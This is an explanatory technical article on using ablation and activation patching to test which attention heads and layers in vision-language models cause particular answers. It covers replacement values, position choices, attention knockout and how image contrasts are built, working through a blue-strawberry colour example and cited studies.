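# Ablation and activation patching as causal tests of components in multimodal transformers

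## Multimodal transformers and what it means to intervene on their parts

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data, most often images and text. The most common kind, the vision-language model, takes an image and a question and produces an answer in words. Researchers use two main methods to find out which part of such a model produces a given behaviour. Ablation replaces a part's output with a value meant to carry no information about the current input. Activation patching runs the model on one input but replaces a part's activation (the numbers it computes) with its activation from a contrasting input.

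*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) studies a case that shows what these tests are for. A vision-language model is given a photograph of a strawberry recoloured blue. When the question is "What color is a strawberry usually?", the right answer is red, though models often answer blue. When the question is "What color is this strawberry here?", the right answer is blue. Because the picture is the same both times, something inside the model has to turn a small change of wording into a choice between the pixels and the facts stored during training. The images come from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), which gives each object an unlikely colour and excludes near swaps such as red for orange to keep the conflict clear.

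Suppose someone suspects that one of the hundreds of attention heads in the model determines whether it outputs "red" or "blue". They could check whether the head attends to the strawberry, or train a classifier to read the colour from the head's output. Neither test would settle whether the head controls the answer, because of how the parts of the model fit together.

### From picture and question to answer

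A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and from then on computes only with vectors, so it can also process an image that has been converted into vectors. A second network, the vision encoder, cuts the image into small patches and produces a vector for each, and a connecting network converts these vectors to the size that the language model uses. In the Qwen3-VL models, the connector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single visual token, according to the technical report (Qwen, 2025). The language model then receives one sequence containing the visual tokens and the question, and the visual tokens usually make up most of it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, count hundreds of image tokens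 per picture against about 20 text tokens in their test question, and they note that an image token, unlike a word, has no explicit meaning of its own.

Qwen3-VL feeds visual tokens into the language model at the input, and it also adds features from three levels of the vision encoder directly to the language model's first three layers. Swapping only the visual tokens at the input therefore leaves some information from the original image in place.

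Other models keep the image out of the text sequence. *Flamingo* (2022) inserts new layers between the layers of a frozen language model. In these new layers, text positions draw on the image vectors through cross-attention, which is attention from one sequence to another. Each new layer has a gate that starts closed, so before training the combined model gives the same results as the original language model. An experimenter can remove the image by shutting off the new layers, which leaves every head of the original language model intact. In a model like Qwen3-VL, the same head can carry information from both the text and the image, and removing such a head removes both.

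Inside the language model, each position in the sequence has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Layers add to this vector; they do not overwrite it. For text-only GPT models, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the state of position $i$ after layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the attention sublayer and $m$ that of the MLP sublayer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that processes one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, and it does so through several heads that run in parallel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who worked with small text-only models, give the output of one head at position $i$ in a form equivalent to

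$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual vector at position $j$. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ set how much the head takes from each position, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ set what it takes and what it adds to the residual stream. A plot of the attention weights therefore doesn't show what the head takes or adds.

Each attention head and MLP sublayer adds its own term to the residual vector, so the vector is the sum of the original token vector and all the terms added so far. Removing a head means deleting or replacing its term. A part that can be changed separately in this way is usually called a component. The effects of components do not add up in the same way, because later layers compute non-linear functions of the whole vector. Changing one term therefore also changes many of the later terms.

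At the last position, the model converts the final vector $h$ into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the standard formulas, given in *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), token $t$ has a vector $w_t$, its logit is $z_t = w_t^\top h$, and its probability is $e^{z_t}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. A head can therefore raise the logit of "red" directly, by adding a vector that aligns with $w_{\text{red}}$, or indirectly, by changing what later components add.

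CLIP, a widely used model, has a different design and generates no text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes two separate encoders, one for images and one for text, that each output a single vector. The model compares the two vectors by cosine similarity, and it classifies an image by picking the caption with the highest score. Researchers have to use that similarity to measure the effect of an intervention on CLIP, since there is no answer token. No component receives both image and text before the final comparison, so no head in CLIP could do what the suspected strawberry head does. Researchers can still study individual heads in the image encoder. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) matched individual heads to short descriptions, some about where a photograph was taken and others about how many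 people are in it.

### Two measures of a changed answer

We can measure how much a head matters by how far intervening on it shifts the logit difference, which is the model's score for one answer token minus its score for a competing one. Suppose that on the "usually" question, "red" gets a logit of 15 and "blue" a logit of 13. The difference is 2, so by the probability formula "red" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as "blue". If ablating the head changes the logits to 13.5 and 14, the difference falls to −0.5, a shift of 2.5, and the model's answer changes from red to blue.

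The flip rate is the share of examples on which an intervention changes the answer. If ablating the head changes the answer on 30 of 40 recoloured images, the flip rate is 0.75.

The logit difference and the flip rate each miss changes that the other detects. A fall in the logit difference from 6 to 0.5 is large but adds nothing to the flip rate, while a fall from 0.1 to −0.1 is trivial but counts as a full flip. The logit difference compares only two tokens, so if the logits for "red" and "blue" both drop by ten and an unrelated word becomes the top prediction, the difference doesn't change. The definition of a flip can also vary. Lietzow and colleagues count any change in the top token when they patch, but only a change from the expected answer to the competing one when they ablate. A damaged model that produced gibberish would score high under the first definition and zero under the second.

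### Why looking inside is not enough

People first tried attention maps, which are easy to draw and often look sensible. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation*, a study of text models, that very different attention patterns can yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines the term, and that the alternative patterns did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude from this dispute, in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that attention maps are good for generating hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the heads.

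Evidence from vision-language models is consistent with this. Kim and colleagues estimated each head's contribution by ablating many combinations of heads, and found no significant correlation between that contribution and the head's attention to the image. In the LLaVA family, heads in early layers attend strongly to the image but contribute little. For individual image tokens, however, the same work finds a correlation of 0.70 between attention and contribution in one LLaVA model, though many high-attention tokens are unnecessary. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, report a similar contrast. They find a correlation of 0.001 between how sharply a model's attention concentrates and whether its answer is right, yet masking the most-attended 30% of patches lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points.

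Intuition is no better at predicting which patches matter. *Where To Look?* (2026) measured the causal effect of individual image tokens in CLIP on 100 examples and found a correlation of 0.062 between that effect and how much the token's patch overlapped the object in the query.

The other popular method is the probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property, such as a colour, from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not, in the words of *CueClash* (2026), "whether or not the model uses it". Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this difference in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a text-only model. A probe could tell from BERT's vectors whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label. When they erased the directions that carried this information, BERT's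 word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing part-of-speech information in the same way cut it to 62%, while erasing an equal number of random directions left it at 90%. Probes could easily read both properties, but only part of speech affected the output at that point in the network.

Probes can also fail where the information is present. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) showed grey pictures to vision-language models and probed for the object's usual colour. In two of the models, the colour became harder for a linear probe to read in the vision encoder, then easier again inside the language model. The colour information was presumably present throughout, but in a form that a linear probe reads poorly.

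The clearest multimodal example is *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which showed models edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs, and asked for the number of legs. The models mostly gave the familiar number. Yet in about half of these failures for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 62.5% for a 7-billion one, a probe on some middle layer assigned the true count more than half of the probability. The researchers then ran the smaller model on the normal picture, but replaced the last position's state with the one from its run on the edited picture. At layers 4 to 10, the swap had almost no effect. At layer 27, it moved the logit difference between the two counts by 0.223 on average, about three quarters of the 0.301 produced by swapping the final state. The weak effect in the early layers is limited evidence, because the swap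 changed only one position and later layers could still draw on the unedited picture. Even so, the experiment helps distinguish where the count is readable from where changing the state changes the answer, which the probe alone could not do.

Neural networks suit this kind of test unusually well. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that researchers can run a model twice on the same input, changing only one part, whereas in a drug trial nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. In the strawberry example, this means keeping the picture and the question, altering the one head, and measuring the new logit difference.

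### From pruning to tracing

These experiments began with text. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the heads of a translation model to zero one at a time and found that only 8 of the 96 in its encoder changed translation quality significantly, four of them for the better. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of 48 encoder heads, with some retraining and almost no loss of translation quality, and the heads with recognisable functions were the last to be removed. In 2020 Vig and colleagues introduced causal mediation analysis, changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measuring how much of the resulting shift from "she" to "he" passed through particular heads and neurons. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing. They added noise to the words "The Space Needle" so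 that GPT-2 XL no longer answered "Seattle", then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones recovered the answer. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) applied the method to BLIP, a vision-language model that takes in the image through cross-attention. They added noise to all 577 patch vectors of a picture and restored states one by one. Only the last layer of BLIP's question encoder and the last three of its answer decoder had much effect, which could mean that the image has no influence until the late layers, or that the last layers override whatever earlier ones contributed. Palit and colleagues restored the full state of a token at a given layer, which cannot isolate the effect of a single head, whereas Lietzow and colleagues patch and ablate individual heads and MLP sublayers.

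## How a component is ablated and what is put in its place

A transformer cannot run with a head missing, because the matrix that follows the heads takes a vector from each of them. To remove a head, an experimenter therefore has to put another vector in place of its output. The effect on the answer depends on the replacement vector, the sequence positions where it is inserted, and the point in the computation where the swap happens.

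### One head, step by step

Suppose the suspected strawberry head is head $h$ in some layer. The model runs as usual up to that layer. At each position $i$, the head then computes the weighted sum in its output formula, $z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h W_V^h x_j$. The model joins the vectors from all the heads end to end and multiplies the result by the output matrix. Each head has its own block of columns in that matrix, $W_O^h$, so the attention sublayer's contribution is a sum with one term per head:

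$$a_i = \sum_h W_O^h z_i^h$$

The experimenter intervenes between these two operations and overwrites $z_i^h$ with a replacement vector $r$, so that the head's term becomes $W_O^h r$. The other heads in the layer keep their values because they run in parallel. The MLP in the same layer and all later layers compute their outputs from the altered residual vector, and the experimenter compares the new logits with the old ones. If the model generates an answer of several tokens, the experimenter must repeat the replacement for every token. In the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-13B, *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (2026) sets a head's vector to zero in every forward pass (one run of the model, which produces one token).

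It is easy to make the swap in the wrong place. After the multiplication by the output matrix, every number in $a_i$ is a sum over all the heads, so no head has entries of its own. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of $a_i$, which removes a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Huang ran the faulty and the correct version on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a text-only model, using a task in which the model completes a repeated four-word sequence. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Because the faulty version still runs and produces a ranking, the mistake is not apparent from its output.

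Some work uses "ablation" for a different operation. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) multiplies a head's weight matrices by a small number $\epsilon$. Scaling $W_V$ or $W_O$ this way shrinks the head's output towards zero. Scaling the query or key matrix makes all the attention scores nearly equal, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to and still adds an average of their values to the residual stream. This tests whether it matters where the head attends, but doesn't remove the head from the model.

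### Four replacement values

Let $z(x)$ be the head's output on input $x$, and let $D$ be the set of inputs under study. Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's prediction on $x$, and $M(x, r)$ the model's prediction when the head's output is set to $r$. The loss $L$ measures how far two predictions differ. We can write the head's output as $z(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average over $D$ and $\delta(x)$ is its deviation from that average on $x$.

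| Ablation | Replacement $r$ | What it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ | nothing from the head |
| Mean | $\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[z(x')]$ | $\delta(x)$ | the average content |
| Resample | $z(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$ | $\delta(x)$ | the average content, plus another input's deviation |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(M(x,a), M(x))]$ | everything that depends on $x$ | the constant that does the least damage |

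On every question about colour, the strawberry head might both raise the logits of colour words in general and favour one particular colour. Replacing its output with a mean over colour questions would then keep the first effect and remove the second. A mean can therefore understate the importance of a head that does the same useful thing on every input in $D$. If $D$ also contained other kinds of questions, the mean would lose much of the first effect too. Zero ablation removes both effects, so the model might stop answering with a colour at all. Resample ablation, which is also a form of activation patching, keeps the first effect but makes the head favour the colour of some other object.

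Li and Janson introduce optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, where they ask how well the model could have done without the component. They distinguish two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the current input. Spoofing is harm from the replacement itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one, or conflict with what other components carry and put later layers into states that never occurred in training. They want a measure of importance to capture only deletion.

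Li and Janson argue for using the optimal constant $a^*$, which minimizes the expected loss $g(a)$ when a constant $a$ replaces the component. The expected loss is $g(0)$ under zero ablation, $g(\mu)$ under mean ablation, and an average of $g$ over many values under resample ablation, so none of these can be lower than $g(a^*)$. Like the other three replacements, $a^*$ carries no information about the current input, so it deletes just as much, and any loss above $g(a^*)$ must come from spoofing. No formula gives $a^*$, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

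Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with a constant fitted to minimize the loss, was tested in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median head or MLP sublayer, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the damage that zero ablation did to a typical component was unrelated to the information the component carried. These figures are for one task in one small text-only model. Like the mean, the optimal constant can also raise the logits of all names, so a head that did only this would look unimportant.

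### How much the replacement value matters

Huang notes that a head output of exactly zero never occurs in training, so part of the measured effect may be generic damage, meaning performance lost because the network was disturbed at all. How far zero is from a typical activation depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in grammatical judgements in several text-only models, replacing their activations once with zeros and once with a mean. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the average activation was already close to zero, and the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Much of the concern about zero ablation rests on experiments with GPT-2, so it may apply less to newer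 models.

In 2024 the picture looked worse. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how researchers test a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. They listed six choices on which the result of such a test depends:

- how finely the experimenter divides the model (layers, heads or neurons, for instance)
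- whether the ablation replaces a component's whole output or only what one later component receives from it
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether the experimenter destroys the signal in a normal run or restores it in a corrupted one
- whether the ablation covers the circuit or everything outside it

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations of ablation choices. Miller and colleagues then retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit for the "Mary and John" task. Its discoverers had replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with mean values and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Resample ablation gave a lower score, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only at specified ones. Ablating single connections gave a median score well over 100%. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute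 the mean.

A toy example from the same work shows why no single replacement value is correct. The model is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports, at each position, the share of preceding characters that are the letter x. One of its connections carries useful information only about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another input, so the connection doesn't count. Before choosing a method, an experimenter has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task, because that determines whether the connection belongs in the circuit.

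More recent results on text-only models suggest that zero and mean ablation often give similar results. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, first with zero ablation and then with mean ablation. They computed a separate mean for each token position, over altered prompts with a different right answer. For circuits made of heads and MLP sublayers, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits found by their main method, the average necessity score was 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means. That score subtracts the drop from ablating a random set of components in the same way, which probably cancels some of the generic damage that zeros cause. Agreement was weaker for circuits made of single neurons, whose score in one Llama model was 0.49 with zeros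 and 0.36 with means.

Results for small groups of heads are similar. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means, a difference smaller than the variation between random samples of the test data.

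The methods stop agreeing when the experimenter ablates most of the model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), also on text-only models, reports that zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven points of each other when used to remove a chosen set of components. When the researchers kept only that set and replaced everything else, the original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros also remove components that push against the answer, so the answer can survive for reasons unrelated to the components that remain.

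In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid depending on any single replacement. They divide a small language model's weights into parts and require the model's output to stay nearly the same under many partial ablations of the parts it supposedly doesn't need, including combinations chosen to change the output the most.

### Averages and positions in a vision-language model

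The replacement mean is harder to define when the input includes an image, because image and text tokens can have quite different typical activations. Most of the sequence is image tokens, so an average over all positions mostly reflects them and would be a strange value to insert at a text position.

Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, deal with this by computing separate means for the two kinds of token. For module $m$ in layer $\ell$, the image mean is

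$$\mu_{\ell,m,\text{img}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|P^{(n)}|}\sum_{t \in P^{(n)}} a^{(n)}_{\ell,m}(t)$$

where $P^{(n)}$ is the set of image positions in example $n$ and $a^{(n)}_{\ell,m}(t)$ is the module's output at position $t$. Averaging within each example first stops large pictures, which have more tokens, from dominating. The same vector then goes into every image position, so this ablation removes the differences between parts of a picture as well as the differences between pictures. Li and Subramani could keep a separate mean for each position because position 5 plays a similar role in many prompts built from one template. Image position 200 may show sky in one photograph and a strawberry in the next.

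Chowdhury and colleagues also compared the image mean, zero, Gaussian noise and the activation of one randomly chosen real image token as replacement values in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They replaced the outputs of the attention and MLP projections (the matrix multiplications inside those sublayers) at the image positions, first in layer 0 only, then in layers 0 and 1, and so on through the network. They used 100 examples to compute the averages and another 100 to measure accuracy on each of three benchmarks: POPE (whether an object is present), WhatsUp (spatial relations) and ScienceQA (science questions about pictures).

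Replacing outputs with the mean preserved accuracy most consistently across the early layers. Zeros and noise did more damage as soon as the replacement began, particularly on ScienceQA. The random real token did about as well as the mean in some layers, but its results varied more, depending on which token was drawn. Chowdhury and colleagues plot these results as curves and do not quantify the gaps. They show that an early layer can look important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation in the same model on the same questions. The model mostly needs such a layer's average output at the image positions.

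The study's purpose was to speed up models by skipping computation, so the best replacement was the one that did the least damage. That criterion is not enough on its own for measuring importance, because the mean does little damage partly by leaving useful content in. The results with the mean are still informative. Replacing image-token outputs did little damage in many early and late layers but a lot in a middle band, roughly layers 14 to 21 in this model, while replacing text-token outputs was harmful at most depths. Varying the number of examples behind the mean from 1 to 500 made little difference, unlike in the GPT-2 circuit test, perhaps because one picture already supplies hundreds of tokens to average.

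The experimenter must also choose the positions at which to ablate. A head produces an output at every position, and in a typical model the image comes before the question, so the outputs at image positions cannot depend on the question. Ablating the strawberry head at the image positions tests whether it helps to process the picture, while ablating it at the last position tests whether it helps to produce the answer there, and changes one vector instead of hundreds. If the head's output matters at the word "usually", ablating it only at the last position will not detect that effect. Ablating it at all positions will, but it won't show which positions mattered, and it causes more generic damage.

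The right mean to insert can also depend on the positions and the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which studies text-only models, uses two different means. To measure performance on tasks taught through a few examples in the prompt, it inserts the head's average output at the last token over 29 such tasks. To measure word prediction on ordinary documents, it inserts an average over natural text at every position.

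### Attention knockout

Attention knockout removes only chosen connections, so it can cut off what a head takes from the picture and leave what it takes from the text. The attention weights come from scores $s_{ij}$, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that add up to 1. For a set $R$ of connections from position $i$ to position $j$, the experimenter changes the scores to

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \infty \cdot \mathbf{1}[(i,j) \in R]$$

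which is in essence the formula in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The blocked connections get a weight of exactly zero, and the softmax scales up the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1. If a head gave 60% of its attention to image tokens, blocking them multiplies each of its other weights by $1/0.4$, or 2.5. Knockout therefore also makes the head draw more heavily on the text, and a changed answer could come from either effect.

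Other versions treat the freed attention differently. To avoid unnatural activations, Kim and colleagues replaced the keys and values of the image tokens with averages. The head can still attend to image positions but receives only average image content from them. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) multiplies a CLIP head's attention weights on image tokens by a factor $\beta$ and leaves unchanged its weight on the class token, a special token at the start of the sequence.

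Comparing knockout with ablation of the whole head can reveal what the head contributes. For example, if the strawberry head detects the word "usually" and passes that on to later layers, ablating the whole head would change the answer, but blocking its attention to the image might not. A null result from knockout does not prove that the head uses no image information, because earlier layers may have already moved that information into text positions, where the head can still pick it up.

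The choice of positions can reverse the result here too. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to image tokens in every head of Qwen2.5-VL-32B from a chosen layer onwards. The model's task was to count objects of a given colour in synthetic scenes. When the model answered at once, blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy if the block began before about layer 44, but blocking the answer's tokens made no measurable difference at any layer. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, blocking the tokens it generated did lower accuracy. The loss was about two thirds as large when the block began after 32 generated tokens as when it began after one, and it was small when the block began after 64.

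An experimenter who tested only immediate answers and only the answer's tokens could have concluded that the model doesn't need the image while it generates text. Osaka and colleagues interpret such null results cautiously, because accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions, and other routes may compensate for the blocked one. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* adds that knockout measures how much the model's performance drops when a path is blocked, not whether the model normally uses that path.

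### What a claim of necessity has to state

The choice of measure can also affect whether a component appears necessary. When *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* zeroed three of LLaVA-1.5-13B's 1,600 heads, the model's accuracy at choosing between "left" and "right" barely changed. The logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers fell from about 0.85 to 0.74, a small but statistically clear change. In Huang's GPT-2 experiments, the model got 0% on a set of addition problems before any ablation, so accuracy could not have shown that any head was necessary.

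The choice of inputs matters for a similar reason. For each benchmark, Chowdhury and colleagues chose layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B in which mean replacement at the image positions kept accuracy within 3% of normal on 100 examples. On the full tests, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.8% on POPE, but from 75.2% to 64.8% on ScienceQA. The image computation in the layers chosen for ScienceQA therefore mattered for the other two thousand questions, even though replacing it had little effect on the first hundred.

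The claim "this head is necessary for the colour answer" is incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the head's output, at which positions, and how the effect was measured. For example, one researcher might find that replacing the head's output at the last position with its mean over 200 questions about recoloured objects lowers the logit difference between "red" and "blue" by 2.5 on average. Another might zero the same head at every position, count changed answers, and find no effect, and both results could be right.

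## How activation patching works and what it misses

Ablating the strawberry head shows whether the model can still name the right colour without it. But a head's output can carry several kinds of information, and ablation removes them all. Activation patching is more selective. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, patching mostly preserves the information they share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a text model completing "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that deal with the language.

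### One patch, step by step

To test the strawberry head, the experimenter uses the same image of a blue strawberry with two questions. The experimenter first runs the model on "What color is a strawberry usually?" and caches (saves) the output of every head. The experimenter then runs the model on "What color is this strawberry here?" and overwrites the chosen head's output, as in ablation, but with that head's cached output from the first run. At the end, the experimenter reads the logits for "red" and "blue", then repeats the second run for the next head.

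By convention, one run is called clean and the other corrupted, even when neither input has anything wrong with it. Let the "usually" run be the clean one. The restoration score is the share of the gap in logit difference (LD) between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

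Suppose "red" and "blue" get logits of 15 and 13 in the clean run, a difference of 2, and logits of 10 and 16 in the corrupted run, a difference of −6. With the patch, the corrupted run gives 11 and 15, a difference of −4. The score is $(-4+6)/(2+6)$, or 0.25. The model still answers "blue", so the patch adds nothing to the flip rate. A score can fall below 0 if the patch moves the logit difference away from its clean value, or exceed 1 if the patch moves it past that value. The score means little when the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference, because the denominator is close to zero.

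Palit and colleagues use the same fraction but replace the logit difference with the probability of the right answer. The two versions can rank components differently. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, and they trust the logit difference most. But in the corrupted run, the wrong answer usually has a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower the wrong answer's logit and appear to restore the right answer. Checking the two logits separately helps to detect this. In the example, half of the improvement came from an increase in the logit for "red" and half from a decrease in the logit for "blue".

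### Denoising and noising

The patch above, which copied a clean activation into the corrupted run, is called denoising. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to measure how much of the clean behaviour is lost. Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of sufficiency and noising as a test of necessity.

Noising and denoising can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two imaginary circuits, in which components A and B feed a third component, C, that determines the answer. In the first circuit, C needs both A and B. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run (denoising) does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run (noising) breaks the answer. In the second circuit, either A or B is enough. Restoring A then brings the answer back, while corrupting A does nothing, because B still works. Using only denoising would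 therefore miss both components in the first circuit, and using only noising would miss both in the second.

Denoising a late component also restores the effects of earlier components that feed into it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", using an early head that copies "Nobel" to the next position and a later neuron that detects the combination. Restoring the neuron alone recovers "Prize", because its cached value already reflects the head's output in the clean run. A high restoration score for a late component therefore doesn't show that the component performed most of the computation.

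Noising is also a form of ablation. It replaces the head's output $z(x)$ with $z(x')$, as resample ablation does with a single draw. Resample ablation chooses $x'$ at random, which disrupts everything about the head that varies across the inputs under study. In the strawberry experiment, $x'$ is the same picture with the other question, so noising disrupts only what depends on the question. Like mean ablation, it therefore misses an effect that is the same on both questions, such as raising the logits of all colour words.

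### Building the contrast when there is an image

Changing one thing in a photograph without changing the rest is much harder than swapping one word in a sentence to get another ordinary sentence. Palit and colleagues avoided this problem in BLIP by corrupting the whole image with noise. They multiplied its patch vectors by random values and tried standard deviations from 0.1 to 30. With too little noise, the corrupted run is nearly the same as the clean one, and with too much, restoring any single state can't recover the answer. They chose a standard deviation of 5. The average restoration did not fall steadily as the noise increased, and they could not explain why.

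*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the noise with pairs of real photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The question offers two answers, one of which matches the clean photograph. In BLIP's MLP sublayers, patching with noise showed effects only in the last layer, whereas patching with the photograph pairs also showed effects in the middle layers. The late effects that Palit and colleagues found may therefore come partly from the noise rather than from how BLIP normally uses an image.

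One argument for photograph pairs is that the model sees only natural images. Golovanevsky and colleagues also got similar results when an image generator repainted one part of a photograph. They note that earlier work had found middle layers to be important, but this is weaker support because a method can match expectations for the wrong reasons. The labels fix the subject, action and object, but the pose and background can still differ between the two photographs. Repainting keeps more of the scene constant, though it sometimes adds errors such as extra fingers.

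Noise remains in use because it works with any picture and any model. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied it to five models from four families, including one that receives the image through cross-attention. They added noise at three times the normal standard deviation to all visual tokens, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then restored one attention or MLP sublayer at a time. Their "indirect effect" and "total effect" are the numerator and denominator of the restoration score.

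The questions were about objects that were not in the picture, and Liu and colleagues compared cases where the model correctly said "no" with cases where it hallucinated and said "yes". Between 26 and 48 sublayers per model had clearly different effects in the two groups. Liu and colleagues call the sublayers with larger effects on correct answers the grounding pathway. On hallucinated answers, restoring these sublayers pushed all five models towards the wrong answer on average. Some of this reversal follows from the set-up, because the clean run itself preferred the wrong answer on those questions, so restoring its activations should tend to bring that answer back. The noise erases the whole picture, so the method finds sublayers that carry any useful image content, not only those that deal with the object in question.

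Using one image with two prompts, as Lietzow and colleagues do with the recoloured strawberry, requires no image corruption. When the image comes first, the activations at its positions are identical in both runs, so any effect must come from patching the question positions or later ones. This method is well suited to finding a component that determines whether the answer relies on the pixels or stored knowledge, but it cannot find one that extracts the colour from the picture in the same way regardless of the question.

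### Where the patch goes

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested how much the choice of positions matters in vision-language models. They ran models on pictures such as a blue banana, copying in residual-stream states from a run on a yellow banana, and counted how often the answer changed from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. In each model they patched the first layer at which the logit lens gives "blue" a higher logit than "yellow", typically 36% to 71% of the way through the network. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion to logits to a state from an earlier layer.

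The table gives the flips per 100 pictures for six of the nine models they patched.

| Model | All positions | Image positions only | Text positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-Next | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Patching only the last token, which is common practice with text-only models, flipped 0% to 1% of answers.

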